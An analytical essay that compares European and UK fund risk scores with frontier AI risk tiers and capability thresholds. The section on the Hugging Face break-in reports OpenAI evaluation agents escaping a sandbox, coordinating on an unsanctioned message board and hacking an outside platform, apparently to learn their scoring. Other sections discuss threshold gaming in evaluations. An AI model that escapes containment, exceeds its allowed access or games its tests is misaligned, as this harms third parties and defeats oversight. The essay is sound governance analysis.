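# What financial risk labels teach about risk tiers for frontier AI models

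## What fund risk scores and AI risk tiers are

A fund risk score is a number that regulators require firms to show on retail investment products so that ordinary buyers can compare the products' risks before buying. An AI risk tier is a category assigned to an AI model based on what it can do or how much harm experts expect from it, and it usually determines which safeguards the developer must apply. Both reduce a long technical assessment to one level on a short scale.

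European funds have carried risk scores since 2011, long enough for researchers to study how fund managers responded and what investors thought the numbers meant. Tiers for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) go back only to 2023. AI developers and lawmakers therefore have little experience of their own to draw on as they build their scales, while financial regulators have a good deal, including some bad experiences.

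### Scores on retail investments

A firm that sells a fund knows far more about it than the person buying it, and earns money only if the sale goes through. If each firm chooses its own words for risk, one firm's "cautious" may be another's "balanced." The full prospectus doesn't help much, since few savers will read a hundred pages of legal text. EU lawmakers tried a shortened prospectus in the early 2000s, but it was still long and its contents varied from country to country. In 2009 they replaced it with a two-page document in a fixed format that included a risk score.

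That score was the synthetic risk and reward indicator, or SRRI. It runs from 1 to 7 and measures volatility, the standard deviation of a fund's returns, scaled to one year. The more a fund's value jumps around, the higher its volatility. The fund manager calculates volatility from five years of returns, looks up the matching score and prints it. Every manager uses the same calculation, so two funds with the same history of returns should get the same score.

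The SRRI applied only to UCITS, the EU's standard type of retail fund. A bank could sell a note or an insurance policy that followed the same stock market without having to give the buyer a score. The 2008 financial crisis made this gap hard to ignore, because many households lost money on products whose risks they had not understood. Some held notes that Lehman Brothers had promised to pay, and lost money because the bank collapsed. A measure of past price swings would have given them little warning of the collapse.

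The EU responded with a regulation on packaged retail and insurance-based investment products (PRIIPs). The regulation has applied since January 2018 and introduced the summary risk indicator (SRI). The SRI also runs from 1 to 7, but it combines market risk with credit risk, the risk that whoever owes the investor money fails to pay. Retail funds in the EU switched from the SRRI to the SRI in January 2023.

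Investors find the SRI in the key information document, which they must receive before they buy. The document is at most three sides of A4 and answers set questions: what the product is, what the risks are and what the buyer could get back, what it costs, how long to hold it, and how to complain. A row of seven numbered boxes under the question about risk runs from lower to higher risk, with the product's number highlighted.

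The PRIIPs rules, which Better Regulation reproduces, also require the manufacturer (the firm that creates the product) to state the recommended holding period immediately below the boxes. The manufacturer must add a warning if the risk is significantly higher for someone who holds the product for a different length of time, or if the product may be hard to sell. It must also briefly explain the score and the underlying risks. So a buyer who sees a 3 should also see that the score is based on holding the product for, say, five years, and that cashing in after one year could be significantly riskier.

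The UK left the EU before the 2023 switch and kept the SRRI for its own funds. It is now replacing both European scores. The UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published final rules in December 2025 for "consumer composite investments" (CCIs), its name for funds, structured products and other investments whose returns depend on underlying assets. The CCI score runs from 1 to 10 and describes "risk and return" together. The FCA's *PS25/20* (2025) gives manufacturers considerable freedom over how the new product summary looks, but requires them to calculate costs, risk and return, and past performance to common standards. Firms have been able to use the new summary since April 6, 2026, and the regime comes fully into force on June 8, 2027. In the meantime, a British saver comparing two products may find a 6 out of 7 on one and a 6 out of 10 on the other. This could confuse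 many people, since the FCA estimates that around 19 million UK adults hold retail investment products.

A standard score can measure something other than volatility, and it can be a label instead of a number. In *Risk label for financial products*, Belgium's Financial Services and Markets Authority (FSMA) announced a label in 2014 with five classes and colored arrows, modeled on the energy label for electrical appliances. The FSMA sorted products by the risk that investors would not get their initial investment back at maturity. A guaranteed savings account falls in class 1, an ordinary share in class 4 and an option in class 5.

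### Tiers for AI models

AI developers cannot know in advance every safeguard that a future model will need, but they can state what level of a given ability would call for stronger ones. Such a level is called a capability threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, defines these thresholds as the points at which specific capabilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations."

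AI risk tiers work as if-then rules. For example, if tests suggest that a model could help a novice make a chemical weapon, then the developer has to reliably block such requests and guard the model's weights, the file of numbers that would let a thief run the model without the developer's protections. Anthropic published the first policy of this type in September 2023. Two years later there were twelve, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviews each of them.

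A fund gets one overall risk score, while an AI model gets a separate rating for each kind of danger. The three best-known developers organize these ratings quite differently.

OpenAI's scheme looks the most like a scale. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). In each area a model can reach High, where it could widen existing routes to severe harm, or Critical, where it could open up new ones. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

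Critical was a hypothetical level until 2026. In August, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover flaws that nobody knew about in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks, and it doesn't need human direction at every stage.

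OpenAI began rewriting the framework behind that decision once its models approached the highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The April 2025 version is still the published one, but OpenAI has added other documents alongside it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, to show how the company complies with California and EU law. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged safeguards by stage instead: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release.

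Anthropic no longer defines a ladder of levels for future models. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, the company lists four thresholds:

- AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of known types.
- AI that can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons of this sort.
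- AI with enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- AI that can replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or that plausibly accounts for a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

For each threshold, Anthropic states what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, but it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. Those recommendations mostly call for a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, without specifying which controls would support it. Anthropic still uses the older term "AI Safety Level," or ASL, for safeguards already in place, such as the ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report with its evidence and reasoning, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible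 Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, defines two kinds of level. At the five Critical Capability Levels, a model without extra safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One level each covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and two cover the automation of AI research. Below these, the company has added two Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe. It runs early warning evaluations to see how close a model is to a level, and sets alert thresholds designed to be crossed before the model reaches a Critical level. If a model reaches a Critical level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must accept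 it before release. A Tracked level requires a lighter assessment, with no safety case.

Anyone with a fund's price history and the official method can recompute its SRRI, but no comparable calculation can determine whether a model meets one of these AI thresholds. Stelling and colleagues scored earlier versions of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Anthropic's thresholds for doubling the pace of progress and for the cost of replacing staff are more specific, but a person at the company still has to judge whether a model meets them.

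Legislators have also set tiers. The main example is the EU AI Act of 2024, which sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, imposes heavy duties on others, such as software that screens job applicants, requires disclosure for chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. The Act has two separate tiers for general-purpose models. Every provider has to document its model and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If the model poses "systemic risk," the provider also has to run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a set threshold, and the provider then has to notify the European Commission. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

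The laws also rely on the companies' own tiers. A provider can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, and Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of that framework, although it is not yet clear what would count as a violation.

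### Who bears the consequences

| Scheme | Who assigns the level | Evidence | Main readers | What the level triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRRI, SRI and CCI score | The manufacturer, by an official method | Mostly past price swings; for the SRI, credit risk too | Retail investors and their advisers | A printed score, with explanations and warnings |
| OpenAI: High and Critical | Company leadership, on internal advice | Capability tests and expert judgment | Staff, regulators, the public | Safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too |
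| Anthropic: four thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Tests and other evidence in a Risk Report | Staff, the board, the public (with redactions) | Stronger safeguards and an argument that they suffice |
| Google DeepMind: Critical and Tracked levels | Internal governance bodies | Early warning evaluations and expert judgment | Mostly staff; governments in some cases | A risk assessment; at Critical levels, a safety case and a recommended security level |
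| EU AI Act: systemic risk | The provider notifies; the Commission can designate | Training compute, or signs of comparable capability | The Commission and the provider | Legal duties to test, reduce risk, report incidents and secure the model |

The main difference, shown in the last column, is that a fund score mostly informs a buyer, whereas an AI tier mostly triggers duties for the developer. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, make the related point that current AI thresholds govern what developers must do as capability rises and have little bearing on who may use the resulting model.

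When a fund moves from 4 to 5, its manager has to update a document and may lose some cautious customers, but can go on running the fund exactly as before. Astra's possible Critical rating restricted OpenAI's own work. After determining on August 7 that the model might be Critical, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran it with tools, and applied its strictest security rules to all work involving it. Many of those workloads were still on hold on August 18, when the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The paper estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power of whatever it monitors. The tier was not the only cause, since much of the new security was a response to another unreleased OpenAI model, which had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Still, a Critical rating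 clearly burdens the developer, which gives it a reason to want a low tier whether or not any customer ever looks at it.

This is a difference of degree. Fund companies also like a low score when it helps them sell to cautious savers, and advisers use scores to decide whom a product suits. AI developers also have some reason to want a high rating, because it advertises a powerful model, and OpenAI did give Astra the more burdensome rating. But one such decision is weak evidence of how a company would treat a closer call, and in all three developer schemes the company that bears the burden of a high tier also decides whether its model has reached it.

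### Euphemism, threshold gaming and false reassurance

A score or tier can mislead people in several ways, and three of them come up in both fields.

A euphemism is a name that sounds milder than the level it stands for. "Tracked Capability Level" is close to one. One of Google DeepMind's two Tracked levels applies to a model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control." Someone who hears only that a model has reached a "tracked" level learns that Google DeepMind is watching something, but probably wouldn't guess what. The definition states the risk plainly, so the name misleads mainly when people repeat it without the definition.

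Threshold gaming means changing a product, a test or a report to get a lower tier without lowering the risk to match. For example, a model might cross a cyber threshold when testers give it good tools and a hundred attempts at each task, but stay below it with no tools and a single attempt. A developer that reports only the weaker test gets a lower tier for the same model. Researchers use the word elicitation for the effort to bring out the most a model can do in testing. Elicitation can fall short without any intent to deceive, and an outsider who sees only the tier cannot tell whether the shortfall was deliberate. In a 2024 review of the first year of its policy, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

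False reassurance occurs when a label leads a reader to believe that a product is safer than the evidence shows. It can happen even when the label is correct. For example, a saver might see a fund with a score of 1, mistake it for something like a bank deposit, and invest money they cannot afford to lose. EU rule-makers anticipated this mistake and required every document with an SRRI to state that the lowest category does not mean a risk-free investment.

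## Choosing what the tier measures

Nobody can observe a fund's risk directly, so regulators have to choose a proxy, something firms can measure instead. A scheme with a poor proxy will mislead readers even if every firm follows the rules. European regulators chose volatility for sensible reasons, but some products with low ratings still harmed investors through risks that volatility did not capture.

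### From weekly prices to an SRRI

CESR (2010), a committee of national securities regulators that advised the European Commission, set out the SRRI calculation in its guidelines. The calculation starts with the fund's return in each week of the past five years, meaning the change in price plus any income paid out. If the price falls from 96 to 89 in a week when the fund also pays out 5, the return is −2.1%, because investors who had 96 now have 94, including the payout.

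The fund manager averages the 260 weekly returns from a five-year period, measures how far each return lies from that average, and combines those distances into a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 1.8% and the returns follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the returns will be within 1.8 percentage points of the average.

To get a yearly figure, the manager multiplies by the square root of 52, the number of weeks in a year. Multiplying by 52 itself would give far too much, because good and bad weeks partly cancel out. If one week's return gives no clue to the next, the spread of returns grows with the square root of time. The square root of 52 is about 7.2, so:

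1.8% × √52 ≈ 13%

On CESR's table, a volatility of 13% means a score of 5 out of 7.

CESR wanted a measure that was easy to calculate, easy to supervise and impossible to manipulate, and volatility came close. Volatility also captures many risks at once, because losses from interest rates, exchange rates or a bad bet on oil all show up in a fund's price. But CESR noted that volatility reflects a risk only to the extent that the risk makes the price fluctuate, so a danger that has not yet moved the price adds nothing to the score.

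Volatility also doesn't measure whether a fund is gaining or losing money. A fund that lost exactly 1% every week would lose about 41% in a year, but because its weekly returns never varied, its volatility would be zero and its SRRI would be 1. No real fund behaves like this, but the example shows that the SRRI measures how much a fund's returns vary, not how much money investors lose.

### What the SRI adds

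The EU tried to get closer to losses with the SRI. Annex II of the PRIIPs rules, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2022), contains the full method. For an ordinary fund, the manufacturer goes through these steps:

1. Collect up to five years of returns, daily if possible, and calculate their volatility (σ), skew (μ₁) and excess kurtosis (μ₂). Skew is negative when large losses are more common than equally large gains. Excess kurtosis is high when extreme returns of either kind are more common than a bell curve predicts.
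2. Estimate the value at risk (VaR), the bad outcome that investors should beat 97.5% of the time if they hold the product for the recommended period. With N trading periods in that time, VaR = σ√N × (−1.96 + 0.474μ₁/√N − 0.0687μ₂/N + 0.146μ₁²/N) − 0.5σ²N.
3. Convert the result into an equivalent volatility, which is the volatility that a product with bell-curve returns would need in order to have the same value at risk. With a holding period of T years, it equals (√(3.842 − 2 × VaR) − 1.96) / √T.
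4. Look up the market risk class, from 1 to 7.
5. Work out a credit risk class, from 1 to 6.
6. Combine the two classes into the SRI.

If the same fund has a recommended holding period of five years and we again use weekly returns, N is 260 and σ is 1.8%. With no skew or excess kurtosis in the returns, the value at risk is −0.61. This is a logarithm that corresponds to getting back about 54% of the original investment, so the investor has a one in 40 chance of ending up with less than that. The equivalent volatility is still 13%, but the SRI table puts it in market class 4 because the EU also moved the class boundaries.

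The extra mathematics matters only when returns depart from a bell curve, and even then the correction is small. Herr, Clausse and Vrins (2021), in *Migration to the PRIIPs framework*, tested the change on 200 funds picked at random from 3,721. In 2020, after the Covid crash, the funds' average skew was −2.72 and their average excess kurtosis was 23, both far from a bell curve. With those figures, the example fund's equivalent volatility rises from 13.0% to only about 13.5%. This is because the formula divides skew by the square root of the number of periods and kurtosis by the number of periods, which is large for five years of weekly returns. Herr and colleagues found that the new measure alone changed the class of fewer than 7% of funds in any year they studied.

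Routine choices about the return data had larger effects. In 2021, switching from weekly to daily returns moved 22.5% of the funds into a different class, and using two years of daily returns instead of five moved 37.5%. The EU lets a new fund with daily prices use as little as two years of history. Two funds with identical holdings can therefore get different scores because one opened after a crash.

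The credit step is a bigger improvement on the SRRI. The manufacturer takes the credit rating of whoever has to pay the investor and converts it into a class. The class gets worse if other creditors have first claim on the money, and it can improve if segregated assets back the promise to pay. A weak credit class sets a minimum for the final score, the SRI. The minimum is 3 for class 3, 5 for classes 4 and 5, and 6 for class 6. Classes 1 and 2 don't affect the score.

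For example, suppose an ordinary company with no credit rating sells a five-year note whose payments barely depend on the markets. The note might have a market class of 2, but the missing rating gives it a credit class of 5, so the buyer sees a 5. A pure volatility measure would have shown the buyer a 2. The Lehman notes exposed roughly this gap. The floor is only as reliable as the credit ratings. It also does little for diversified funds, since the rules treat the fund itself as free of credit risk and require a separate assessment only of holdings that make up at least 10% of its assets.

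### What low ratings have missed

In early 2022 a British saver, worried about falls in his pension, moved about £52,600 from a fund that Standard Life rated 5 for volatility into a property fund that it rated 3. Standard Life used its own 1 to 7 scale, which was separate from the SRRI but had the same range. Two days later, the manager suspended the property fund. The fund closed in June, and Standard Life moved his money to a second property fund. By the following March he had lost around 19%.

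The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, rejected his complaint. The ombudsman agreed that he had tried in good faith to reduce his risk and had ended up in the position he was trying to avoid. But volatility ratings are a general guide to how a fund is likely to behave over the long term. They don't set a limit on how far it can fall, and property funds had dropped across the whole market, so the rating of 3 was not an error by that standard.

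The case shows how badly prices can represent a saver's position. For nearly all of the time between the switch in March and the move to the second fund in June, the fund was suspended and he couldn't sell his investment. The recorded value of his savings still rose by £11 over that period, so a volatility calculation based on those months would have made the investment look extremely safe.

Property funds also tend to appear less volatile than they are, because buildings are seldom sold and surveyors estimate their value between sales, usually relying on older evidence. Suppose that a fund's true monthly returns are independent, but each published return is the average of the latest four true returns. The published returns will have half the true volatility, so a fund with a true volatility of 16% will report 8% and have an SRRI of 4 instead of 6.

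The EU's method partly addresses this problem. Manufacturers must add one market class if they have only monthly prices, and must assign a market class of 6 if they price the product less often. But a fund that publishes daily prices based on monthly valuations avoids both rules. Illiquidity itself does not raise the score. For illiquid products, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/653* (2017) requires only a written warning next to the score.

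Rare losses are even harder to catch because they may not have happened yet. A fund that sells disaster insurance can collect premiums for five calm years and earn a low risk score just before a disaster. Loans also pay interest on schedule until the borrower defaults, and their recorded value may hardly move before then if nobody trades them.

Something similar happened to investors in Britain's "low-risk" ready-made portfolios in 2022. DIY Investor's *‘Low-risk portfolios’ post average losses of 12.7%* (2022) reports figures from the research firm Boring Money on 33 portfolios from ten large providers. From January to September, the low-risk portfolios lost 12.7% on average and the high-risk ones lost 11.7%. Eight of the ten worst performers had a low-risk or medium-risk label. These were the providers' own labels, not scores out of 7. But cautious portfolios usually hold a lot of bonds,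 and Boring Money's chief executive said the upheaval in bond markets, especially for UK bonds, was one of the causes.

A reversal over only nine months doesn't prove that the labels were wrong when providers assigned them, since a high-risk portfolio can have a lucky year. The bigger worry is that so many low-risk portfolios fell together. A buyer could have spread savings across several of them and still lost more than 10%, because the portfolios shared a weakness that years of steady bond prices had hidden.

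The economist John Kay went further and objected to the idea of risk behind these scores. McKeever reports in *KIDs risk categorisation is 'positively misleading'* that Kay, speaking at an investment industry conference, referred to the equivalent-volatility formula and argued that the categories lead people to think about risk in ways that do not match "the genuine needs of retail investors." Kay was not a neutral observer, since he was a director of an investment trust, a type of product that had to carry the score. But his objection is serious, because while someone saving for a house next year has good reason to fear a 13% swing, someone saving for a pension in 30 years may have more to fear from a stable fund that barely grows.

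Volatility still sorts funds usefully. Among 518 UK pension funds with data from 1990 to 2021, the SRRI classes roughly matched the type of asset each fund held, such as shares, bonds, property or cash. The SRI does much the same in Herr and colleagues' sample, where about 77% of share funds scored 4 and 71% of bond funds scored 2. A saver who knows nothing about funds can learn something from either indicator. But a step from 4 to 5 on the SRRI scale can mean moving from bonds to shares, a much bigger change than one point suggests. In class 5 and above, which held about two thirds of the pension and mutual funds examined, the SRRI did not help investors judge what risk and return to expect.

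### The UK's extra points

The UK has kept volatility for most products and added corrections for what it misses. Under the final rules in the FCA's *Supporting informed decision making* (2025), manufacturers calculate the standard deviation of returns over ten years, where the SRRI used five, and look up a score from 1 to 10. They then have to adjust it:

- They add at least one point if the product invests in illiquid assets, or if investors may face a delay or an extra cost when they take their money out. A product that meets both conditions gets the point only once, and one that already scores 9 doesn't need it. Products that trade regularly on an exchange are also exempt.
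- They assign a 9 to certain products whatever their past volatility. These include venture capital trusts, which invest in young companies that often fail, and highly leveraged products.
- They assign a 10 if the consumer could lose more than the sum invested, and add a warning.
- They raise the score for other serious risks, such as credit risk or a heavy concentration in a few holdings.

Structured products pay out according to a formula and have no track record of their own, so manufacturers use the EU's equivalent-volatility method instead of past returns.

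The FCA first proposed an automatic 9 for products with very low liquidity. Firms objected that some investments, such as real estate, are hard to sell without being especially likely to lose money. The FCA agreed and settled on the single point.

Both sides had a case, and the compromise shows how hard it is to fit two different risks onto one scale. Suppose a property fund has had a volatility of 4%, which gives it a score of 3, and the extra point raises it to 4. A bond fund with a volatility of 6% also scores 4. The property fund might suspend withdrawals for months while the bond fund pays out within days, but a saver who sees only the score cannot tell them apart. Savers can learn more about this danger from the EU's written warning, if they read it. The FCA also requires a warning about access to the money when liquidity is very low, so British savers should get both the higher score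 and a warning.

A longer history won't always help either. A calculation made at the end of 2021 could not include the bond losses of 2022, whether it covered five years or ten. The minimum scores are more useful here because they don't depend on the product's history. The FCA set them on the basis that young companies often fail and that leverage magnifies losses.

### Compute, tests and thresholds for AI

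An AI model has no price history, so tier designers need other proxies for risk. The simplest is training compute, the number of calculations used to train the model. It plays much the same role as volatility. A developer can calculate it from its own records, and an outsider with access to those records can check the result.

Compute is also known early. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Tiers* that developers can forecast a model's abilities reasonably well from its compute, data and design before training begins. They recommend assigning a provisional tier at that stage so that protections against theft are in place from the start.

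The forecast has known weaknesses. A small model trained for biological research may be more dangerous in that field than a much larger general one. Newer models also gain a lot from extra computation while they work on a problem, which training compute doesn't include. And general progress doesn't improve all dangerous skills evenly. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes results from ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 had fewer successes than the older Claude Opus 4.6.

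Test results measure the dangerous ability itself. ExploitGym has 898 tasks built from real flaws in widely used software. In results from May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54, while most of the other systems solved fewer than 15. These scores clearly separate the models but are much harder to interpret as a measure of safety, because Claude Mythos Preview failed more than four in five tasks and still produced 157 working attacks on real software.

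Caputo and colleagues also point out that models can be strong on one task and weak on a very similar one, so a test may happen to cover the weak one. They add that because elicitation can fall short, test results are only lower bounds on what a model can do. Herr and colleagues found that switching from weekly to daily prices can change the class of more than a fifth of funds. By analogy, the number of attempts and the tools that testers give a model could plausibly matter more than the choice of benchmark.

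A capability threshold is a better guide to danger than a raw score because it describes an ability by its consequences. But it doesn't account for how the model is released or monitored. If one copy of a model runs on a closely monitored service and another is available for anyone to download, both have crossed the same threshold, but the downloadable copy is probably much more dangerous.

### Risk compared with what

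One way to account for the circumstances is to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond some baseline. For example, testers might give one group of volunteers a model and another group only an internet search engine, then compare how far each group gets with a task that resembles part of making a biological weapon. If the two groups do equally well, the model has added little risk on that task, even if it sounds knowledgeable.

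The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1% if nobody has access to AI, 2% once a first model is available, and 2.5% once a second, stronger model is added. The developer of the second model can truthfully report that it adds only half a percentage point. A third developer can then measure from 2.5%. Each release looks minor while the total risk keeps rising. Caputo and colleagues similarly note that most discussion of frontier AI risk is about one company at a time, although society bears the risk from all of them together. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year, would prevent this drift. But it would also attribute to the latest developer risk that would exist without its model.

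The UK's score treats volatility as risk, so a very steady product scores lowest. Some firms told the FCA that this was the wrong comparison because cash savings lose purchasing power through inflation, and they suggested a second scale to show that loss. The FCA agreed that inflation matters but did not require firms to show it, because its importance varies from product to product.

### The case for expected harm

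Caputo and colleagues want tiers to measure expected harm, which accounts for both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Their report came out of a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative organized with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society.

Analysts estimate expected harm by tracing how a model's abilities could lead to damage. They ask who might misuse the model, whether those people could get past its safeguards or steal it, and what they could do next. A company can't obtain some of this information. Governments, for instance, are better placed to know what terrorist groups can do.

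In a made-up example, an attack using a certain model would cause $10 billion in damage. If strong safeguards keep the yearly chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 million a year. If anyone can download the model and the chance is 1 in 50, the expected harm is $200 million a year. A scheme based only on capability would put both cases in the same tier, even though the expected harm is 20 times higher in the second.

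The method also lets developers compare safeguards. If one safeguard halves the chance of an attack and another cuts it by a tenth for the same money, the first is the better choice. Caputo and colleagues suggest a "risk budget," under which a company can pick any combination of safeguards that reduces the risk to a level society accepts. The public can also debate a stated probability of a stated harm more easily than a word such as "severe."

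However, a single average can hide as much as volatility does. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 billion has the same expected value as a certain loss of $10 million, but few people would regard them as equally bad. Caputo and colleagues therefore suggest a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. In their example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. For fairly trivial harm, an 85% chance might be acceptable and a 95% chance unacceptable.

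The obvious objection is that nobody has the data. A fund manager calculates an SRRI from 260 observed returns, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. If experts disagree on whether an attack has a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 10,000 chance, the estimated harm varies by a factor of 100, and the model could land in almost any tier. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in the field and includes estimating severity and likelihood among the stages of risk management with unsolved problems.

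Supporters can point to the nuclear industry, which has also had few meltdowns to learn from. Its engineers estimate how often individual pumps and valves fail, then combine the figures to estimate the chance of a disaster. This method is harder to apply to AI because attackers deliberately look for ways around the safeguards. AI safeguards are also new and change constantly, so there is little history even for the individual parts.

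Caputo and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend numerical estimates only where the evidence can support them. For other risks, they would use written scenarios, with partial versions of a disaster marking the lower tiers. Where scenarios also fail, they would use capability instead. They consider cybersecurity the best candidate for numerical estimates because organizations already record attacks. AI will also probably exploit easy targets before difficult ones, so the early, smaller attacks would provide some of the missing data.

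They also propose safety buffers that put borderline models in the higher tier, with a wider margin where measurement is less certain. The SRI already has a crude buffer of this kind, which adds one class when a fund's score is based on monthly prices. Herr and colleagues found that, averaged over five years, monthly data understated the class for about 12% of funds. The extra class corrected those scores but made the other 88% too high. Overstating that many scores to correct so few might be reasonable for an AI model that could help kill thousands of people, but if the possible harm were minor, it would be a poor trade and companies would soon stop taking the tier seriously.

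Capability thresholds don't fully avoid the problem of scarce data, because choosing them also requires a judgment about harm. A company that requires strong safeguards for a model that can help novices make weapons, but not for one that can write convincing spam, has already made a rough judgment about likelihood and severity. To model expected harm, the company has to write that judgment down. But a precise number can make a guess look more reliable than it is, and as the SRI shows, refining a formula adds little when the underlying data contain few disasters. For now, harm estimates are probably best used to decide where to set capability thresholds and which safeguards are worth their cost, with tests used to determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

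### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents gave the company's tiers an unplanned test. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had breached some of its systems and said it didn't know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that the agent was its own. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that OpenAI had been evaluating the cyber skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased model it called "even more capable." Willison adds that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards for the evaluation.

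The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) describes how they escaped and attacked Hugging Face. According to early accounts, they were trying to get the answers to the test. METR, in an independent investigation published in August, concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored it. METR also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

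OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity. It did not treat any model as possibly Critical until August, so it cannot have rated the unreleased model above High at the time of the attack.

The High rating was not obviously wrong as a measure of ability. It stood for a serious ability to cause harm, and Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already suggested that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack. Perhaps Critical would have been more accurate for the unreleased model, but the larger problem was that High requires safeguards only by the time a model is released. The break-in happened during an internal evaluation, before the model had any outside users to protect against.

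The tier also didn't measure what the agents were inclined to do. A cybersecurity capability rating measures how much damage a model could help cause, and most people imagine a human attacker directing the model, but in this case no one told the agents to attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses both misalignment in training and evaluation and the coverage of safeguards in internal tests.

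An estimate of expected harm would have done better only if the analysts had thought to include an attack that started inside the company's own evaluation. Caputo and colleagues advise looking beyond misuse to failed safeguards and unexpected interactions between systems, which would include 1,200 agents sharing a message board. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage comes closer than a pure ability rating because it also considers how much access and autonomy a model has. Even a perfect measurement of the agents' hacking skills would not have made OpenAI's sandbox harder to escape.

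## Setting the boundaries between tiers

After choosing a proxy, regulators have to decide where one tier ends and the next begins. The SRRI, the SRI and the CCI score all start from volatility, but the 13% fund from the earlier examples gets a different number on each.

| Score | SRRI | SRI (market class) | CCI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.5% to 2% | 0.5% to 5% | 0.5% to 2% |
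| 3 | 2% to 5% | 5% to 12% | 2% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 10% | 12% to 20% | 5% to 9% |
| 5 | 10% to 15% | 20% to 30% | 9% to 12% |
| 6 | 15% to 25% | 30% to 80% | 12% to 16% |
| 7 | 25% and over | 80% and over | 16% to 20% |
| 8 | none | none | 20% to 30% |
| 9 | none | none | 30% to 50% |
| 10 | none | none | 50% and over |
| The 13% fund | 5 | 4 | 6 |

A fund exactly on a boundary gets the higher score. The SRRI bands come from CESR's guidelines, the SRI bands from Annex II of the PRIIPs rules, and the CCI bands from the FCA's final policy. For an ordinary fund with no significant credit risk, the SRI is the same as the market class.

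A scale with more points does not always separate products better. Ewen and Rieger (2018), in *Systemic Impact of the Risk Based Fund Classification*, give the volatility of ten stock indices from 1991 to 2015, which ranged from 16.0% for the MSCI World to 25.5% for the NASDAQ. On the SRRI scale, nine of the ten would score 6. The bands of the EU's seven-point SRI would put five of them in class 4 and five in class 5. The bands of the UK's ten-point CCI scale would divide them into the same two groups, with scores of 7 and 8, because the UK put most of its additional boundaries at other levels of volatility.

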